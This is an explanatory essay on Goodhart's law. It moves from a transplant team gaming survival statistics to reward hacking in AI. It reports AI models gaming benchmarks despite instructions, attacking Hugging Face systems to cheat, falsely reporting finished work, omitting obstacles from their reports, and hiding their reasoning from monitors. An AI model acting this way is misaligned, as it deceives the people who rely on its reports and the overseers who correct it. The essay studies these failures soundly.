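Darryl Young, aged 61, received a new heart at Newark Beth Israel Medical Center on 21 September 2018. He suffered brain damage and never woke up. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, later obtained recordings of staff meetings about him. In April 2019 Mark Zucker, who directed the transplant programme, told colleagues that they "need to keep him alive till June 30 at a minimum". He also warned them not to offer Young's family the option of comfort care until September, a year after the operation.

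The dates mattered because the federal government judged transplant programmes by how many patients were alive after one year. If a programme fell too far below its expected rate, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs federal health insurance, could audit it and eventually stop paying for its transplants. More than 20 programmes had lost this funding in the previous decade, and most closed. Newark had transplanted 38 hearts in 2018, and six of the patients had died within a year, a survival rate of 84.2% compared with 91.5% nationally. A seventh death would have reduced Newark's rate to 81.6%.

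Zucker called the plan "very unethical" but defended it as practical. "You haven't saved anybody if your program gets shut down," he told the team in May. If the programme closed, future patients might have to wait longer for a heart or travel further, so the argument isn't absurd. But it doesn't explain why the family could not know that the doctors expected no recovery. It also depends on the programme being safe enough to be worth protecting, and the survival rate was supposed to help regulators judge that.

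The hospital announced a review. It said its transplant programme had saved countless lives and met all regulatory guidelines. It also said selected remarks "when taken out of context, may distort the intent of conversations". It later said its records showed staff had repeatedly told Young's family about his condition and treatment options.

Federal inspectors found otherwise. According to ProPublica, their report covered a patient whose details matched Young's. Doctors had written "overall prognosis is poor" in the medical record, but the inspectors found no evidence that anyone had told the next of kin. This supports the family's complaint that the doctors kept information from them. The evidence about the motive comes from the recordings.

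Young lived until September 2022, ProPublica later reported, so his transplant counts as a success in the one-year statistic. The saying normally treats survival as the purpose, but here survival to a certain date was the local objective. The purpose was to give Young back a life he could live, or at least to let his family decide what he would have wanted. The pressure on the statistic did not cause his brain damage, so Goodhart's law helps to explain how the team treated him after the operation, but not what went wrong during it.

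Other programmes have protected their survival rates by turning away very sick patients or rejecting imperfect organs. They can do this without falsifying records or deceiving families, but they may deny surgery to people who would have benefited.

### The case for targets

Despite the gaming, the fall in Newark's survival rate was a warning of real problems with care. The inspectors listed ten incidents between January 2018 and April 2019, all in heart or lung transplants. After several botched operations the hospital had recommended improvements, such as checking its blood-pressure monitoring equipment, but the inspectors found no evidence that staff had carried them out. Three heart patients, apparently including Young, suffered brain damage within seven months. CMS concluded that the programme had put patients in "immediate jeopardy", its most serious finding. The hospital disputed this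 and said the inspectors lacked the expertise to judge what had caused the injuries. It still submitted a plan of correction, and regulators lifted the designation.

Without a survival rate, a bad year at Newark might have looked like a series of unrelated misfortunes. Long waits in England persisted for 40 years before the government began to punish managers for them. Poor performance is easy to overlook when nobody measures it, so people who object to a target because of gaming should also consider what performance was like before anyone measured it.

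But a target helps only with the failures it covers. In the 1990s many children died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and the hospital did not try to hide the figures. Bevan and Hood point out that these deaths would not have damaged the hospital's star rating, because the ratings did not count that kind of mortality. The federal inspectors went to Newark because of the news reports, not the survival rate.

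Bevan and Hood would therefore keep targets but make them harder to game. They recommend independent audits of the figures and visits by inspectors who can talk to staff. At Bristol, staff were distressed by what was happening, and a visiting inspector might have learned of it sooner than a statistician. They would also leave some doubt about what inspectors will measure and when, as with speed cameras, where drivers may know the locations but not which cameras are switched on.

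## AI systems that pass the test and fail the task

Targets matter even more in AI development than they did in the English health service, because developers use scores to build systems as well as to judge them. In *reinforcement learning*, a common training method, a system tries many actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers then test the system on a *benchmark*, a fixed set of tasks that is usually scored automatically.

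Nobody can write a formula for a helpful conversation or well-made software, so training and testing rely on proxies. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives three examples: user ratings stand in for helpfulness, benchmark scores for competence, and automated tests for working code. The score is a local objective meant to serve the purpose of useful work.

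### The boat race

A well-known early failure involved the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress around the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained a program to maximise its points, assuming that this would teach it to race. Instead, it found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players.

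Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) retold the story in *Specification gaming* for DeepMind, which had collected around 60 such examples. They define *specification gaming*, also known as reward hacking, as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". In another of their examples, a robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on the height of the red block's underside, so it turned the red block upside down instead.

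Krakovna and colleagues point out that the same behaviour can count as a success or a failure. The circling boat is a success for a researcher who wants to know whether a learning algorithm can find high scores, but a failure for someone who wants the boat to finish the race. The surgeon's word "operation" is ambiguous in a similar way. Krakovna and colleagues blame the badly specified task, not the algorithm, and warn that a better algorithm can make the problem worse because it may find an intricate shortcut that a weaker one would miss.

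### When pursuing a proxy does harm

Proxies often work well enough, so it matters when they don't. The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, examines this with a mathematical model from a 2020 paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In Neth's simplest example, only two things matter, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can fall below zero, and the true value of a situation is their sum:

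true value = x + y

Resources are limited, and each extra unit of either one costs twice as much as the unit before:

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

The best possible situation has equal amounts of x and y, about 3.32 each, for a true value of 6.64. Suppose beauty, y, is hard to measure, so someone maximises x alone. The largest possible x requires y to be zero. That leaves 2^x = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25.

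Whether this is harmful depends on the starting point. The table also shows an intermediate stage, assuming that the optimiser uses up any spare resources before it starts sacrificing y:

| Starting point (x, y) | True value at the start | When spare resources run out | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58, at (3.58, 3) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6, at (4, 2) | 4.25, at (4.25, 0) |

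Pursuing the proxy from (3, 3) ends badly. From (2, 2), the final result is slightly better than the starting point but much worse than the halfway point. Gaining the last quarter unit of x uses up both units of y. The proxy rises throughout, so anyone watching only x would see steady progress.

Neth calls the condition for harm *Actual Balance*. It requires that some feature missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every feasible situation with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. The condition holds at (3, 3), which is worth more than any feasible situation without beauty, since those are worth at most 4.25. It fails at (2, 2), which is worth only 4.

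The result describes where the process ends, but not how long it takes to get there. One remedy Neth considers is to stop when things start getting worse. This doesn't require measuring the true value exactly, but somebody has to notice the decline.

An incomplete proxy can be harmless. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot whose owner cares equally about a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot scores higher for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the reward also covers the bedroom, a higher score never means a worse result for the owner, though the robot may still neglect the kitchen.

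Skalse and colleagues call a proxy hackable if any such reversal is possible. They proved that when a system can choose among all strategies, including random ones, every proxy is hackable except in trivial cases, such as a reward that never varies. But this standard is strict, because a single reversal counts even if training would never produce it. The theorem doesn't show how far real systems' scores diverge from their usefulness.

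### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers some of the best evidence on this, because experts can review the same work that a computer has scored. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. For each problem, an AI model receives a description and the code from before the repair, and has to write a fix. Automated tests, which the model doesn't see, then check that the fix solves the problem without breaking anything else.

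In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of these tests with human judgement. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 AI-written changes from three of the projects. They didn't know whether a person or an AI model had written each change.

Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged about 24 percentage points below the automated scores. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

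An AI system can pass the tests and fail the task without cheating. Some changes passed the tests but didn't properly solve the problem, and others broke code that the tests didn't cover. Many worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The saying fits those cases less well, though poor code makes later repairs harder. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting any change that the maintainers considered more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, but the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their automated test scores.

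The study has important limits. It covered five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and AI companies have released several generations since. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would normally revise the work after a reviewer's comments. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checking tools. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems, and doesn't claim that the models were incapable of producing acceptable work. It warns against assuming that a model that scores 60% could resolve 60% of real problems unaided.

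An AI system can also do the task correctly and fail the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had failed to solve consistently. Experienced engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were so strict that they rejected many correct repairs. One test, for example, required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned.

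METR had checked for this error too, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only one of 27 problems. The two findings are compatible because METR checked whether the tests had rejected particular changes that deserved acceptance, while OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject correct work. OpenAI looked only at problems that its model often failed, but still found flaws in about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

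OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions, presumably because the training data included them. A high score could therefore reflect memory as well as skill. The score can also be too low for a different reason, so subtracting a fixed amount would not correct it. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro.

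The newer benchmark soon had problems too. In June 2026, according to Rogero, the software company Cursor used an AI model to review 731 attempts at it by Claude Opus 4.8. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. That figure depends on the reviewer's accuracy, but it suggests that many of the successes were weak evidence of the model's ability to solve a new problem.

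### Gaming despite instructions

The boat program had no instructions apart from its reward, so it couldn't have known that anyone wanted it to finish the race. Modern language models can read instructions, and in 2025 METR tested whether telling a model not to cheat would stop it. Rogero reprints the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods that the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
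| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the work will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Rogero's table doesn't give the model or the number of attempts, so the differences between the rows may be due to chance, and the 95% doesn't prove that the first instruction backfired. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the behaviour.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain all such cases. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and Rogero reports that some mention an instruction not to cheat and then ignore it. A plausible explanation is that when a model games a test during training and gets a high score, the training makes similar behaviour more likely. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, examined what a model called o3 did when a person's instructions conflicted with what the grading program would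 reward. The model favoured what the program would reward, and did so more strongly as training progressed.

It is less clear whether stronger models game their tests more often. Cursor found that they generally do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, a benchmark paper, found the same pattern, but the exception was Anthropic's Claude models. SpecBench, another benchmark paper, found less gaming in more capable models. METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, and did not consider the results a robust measure of the model's abilities.

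The disagreement may come partly from how difficult the tasks are. Thaman, who built another benchmark for reward hacking, found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start gaming harder versions. A stronger model could therefore look honest on an old test only because it no longer needs a shortcut. Rogero is more confident that gaming has become more sophisticated. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests. The attack harmed people who had no part in the tests.

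### Work that looks finished

Most users of AI don't run formal tests. They read the model's output and its description of the work, then decide whether it looks right. Their impression is another proxy, because a model can produce work that looks right without doing the job.

In April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described this problem in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often leaving them to work alone on large tasks whose results are hard to check. The models would stop early, report that they had finished, and play down or leave out what they had skipped, which was typically the harder part. When he asked a model directly whether it had completed all its instructions, it usually answered that it hadn't.

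Greenblatt calls this "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the models behave as if they were trying to look successful. He suspects the main cause is training on tasks that are hard to grade, where a polished but incomplete answer can earn a good score. He doesn't think the models are sabotaging the work. Asking a second AI model to review the work helps, but the reviewer sometimes accepts a misleading report. Attempts that involved cheating could look better to a reviewer than honest ones while achieving less.

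This is largely one person's experience, and he acknowledges that his way of using the models probably makes the problem more common. But Rogero cites some wider evidence, a study of real coding sessions by the research organisation Transluce. It found high rates of models misreporting their success or weakening the checks on their work, and classed nearly 2% as severe.

Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. But he thought something similar would very likely persist on tasks where even experts struggle to judge the result.

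The problem was still present in November 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the company's safety report on them. Both models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A report that leaves out an obstacle can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, because the reader has no reason to look for what went wrong.

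### How far the analogy goes

The surgeon's saying doesn't seem to have an established use in writing about AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, so applying it to AI is an analogy. The citations in *The operation was successful, but the patient died* come from medicine, war and business. Alignment writers have their own stock comparisons. Krakovna and colleagues use King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who adds the genie in the lamp and the sorcerer's apprentice.

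The saying fits METR's study better than it fits the boat race. In the study, passing the tests was a sensible requirement but didn't guarantee an acceptable change. The boat race is closer to the story of Midas, because the request itself was wrong. Nobody wanted the points for their own sake, and a boat could earn them without racing.

The analogy is weakest on who knows about the failure. In the joke, everyone can see that the patient is dead, and the surgeon says so. An AI system's score may hide its failure. Rogero describes a study by Zech and colleagues of models trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The models had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. This helped them score well on familiar scans, which hid the problem until somebody tested them on scans from elsewhere, where they did much worse.

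The trial of drugs for extra heartbeats is a closer medical parallel than the joke, because researchers found the harm only by comparing deaths. METR's maintainers similarly checked code by judging it separately from the score.

Reinforcement learning also differs from the way surgeons learn. It automatically adjusts a model to raise a score, so a flaw in the score can become part of how the model behaves. The transplant team in Newark was also under pressure over a number, but its members could discuss whether giving in was right, and someone could record the discussion.

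The reasoning that models write out gives developers a partial equivalent of those recordings, since it can reveal that a model is gaming a test. But Rogero reports that if developers lower a model's reward in training when its reasoning reveals gaming, the model may learn to hide its reasoning and keep gaming.
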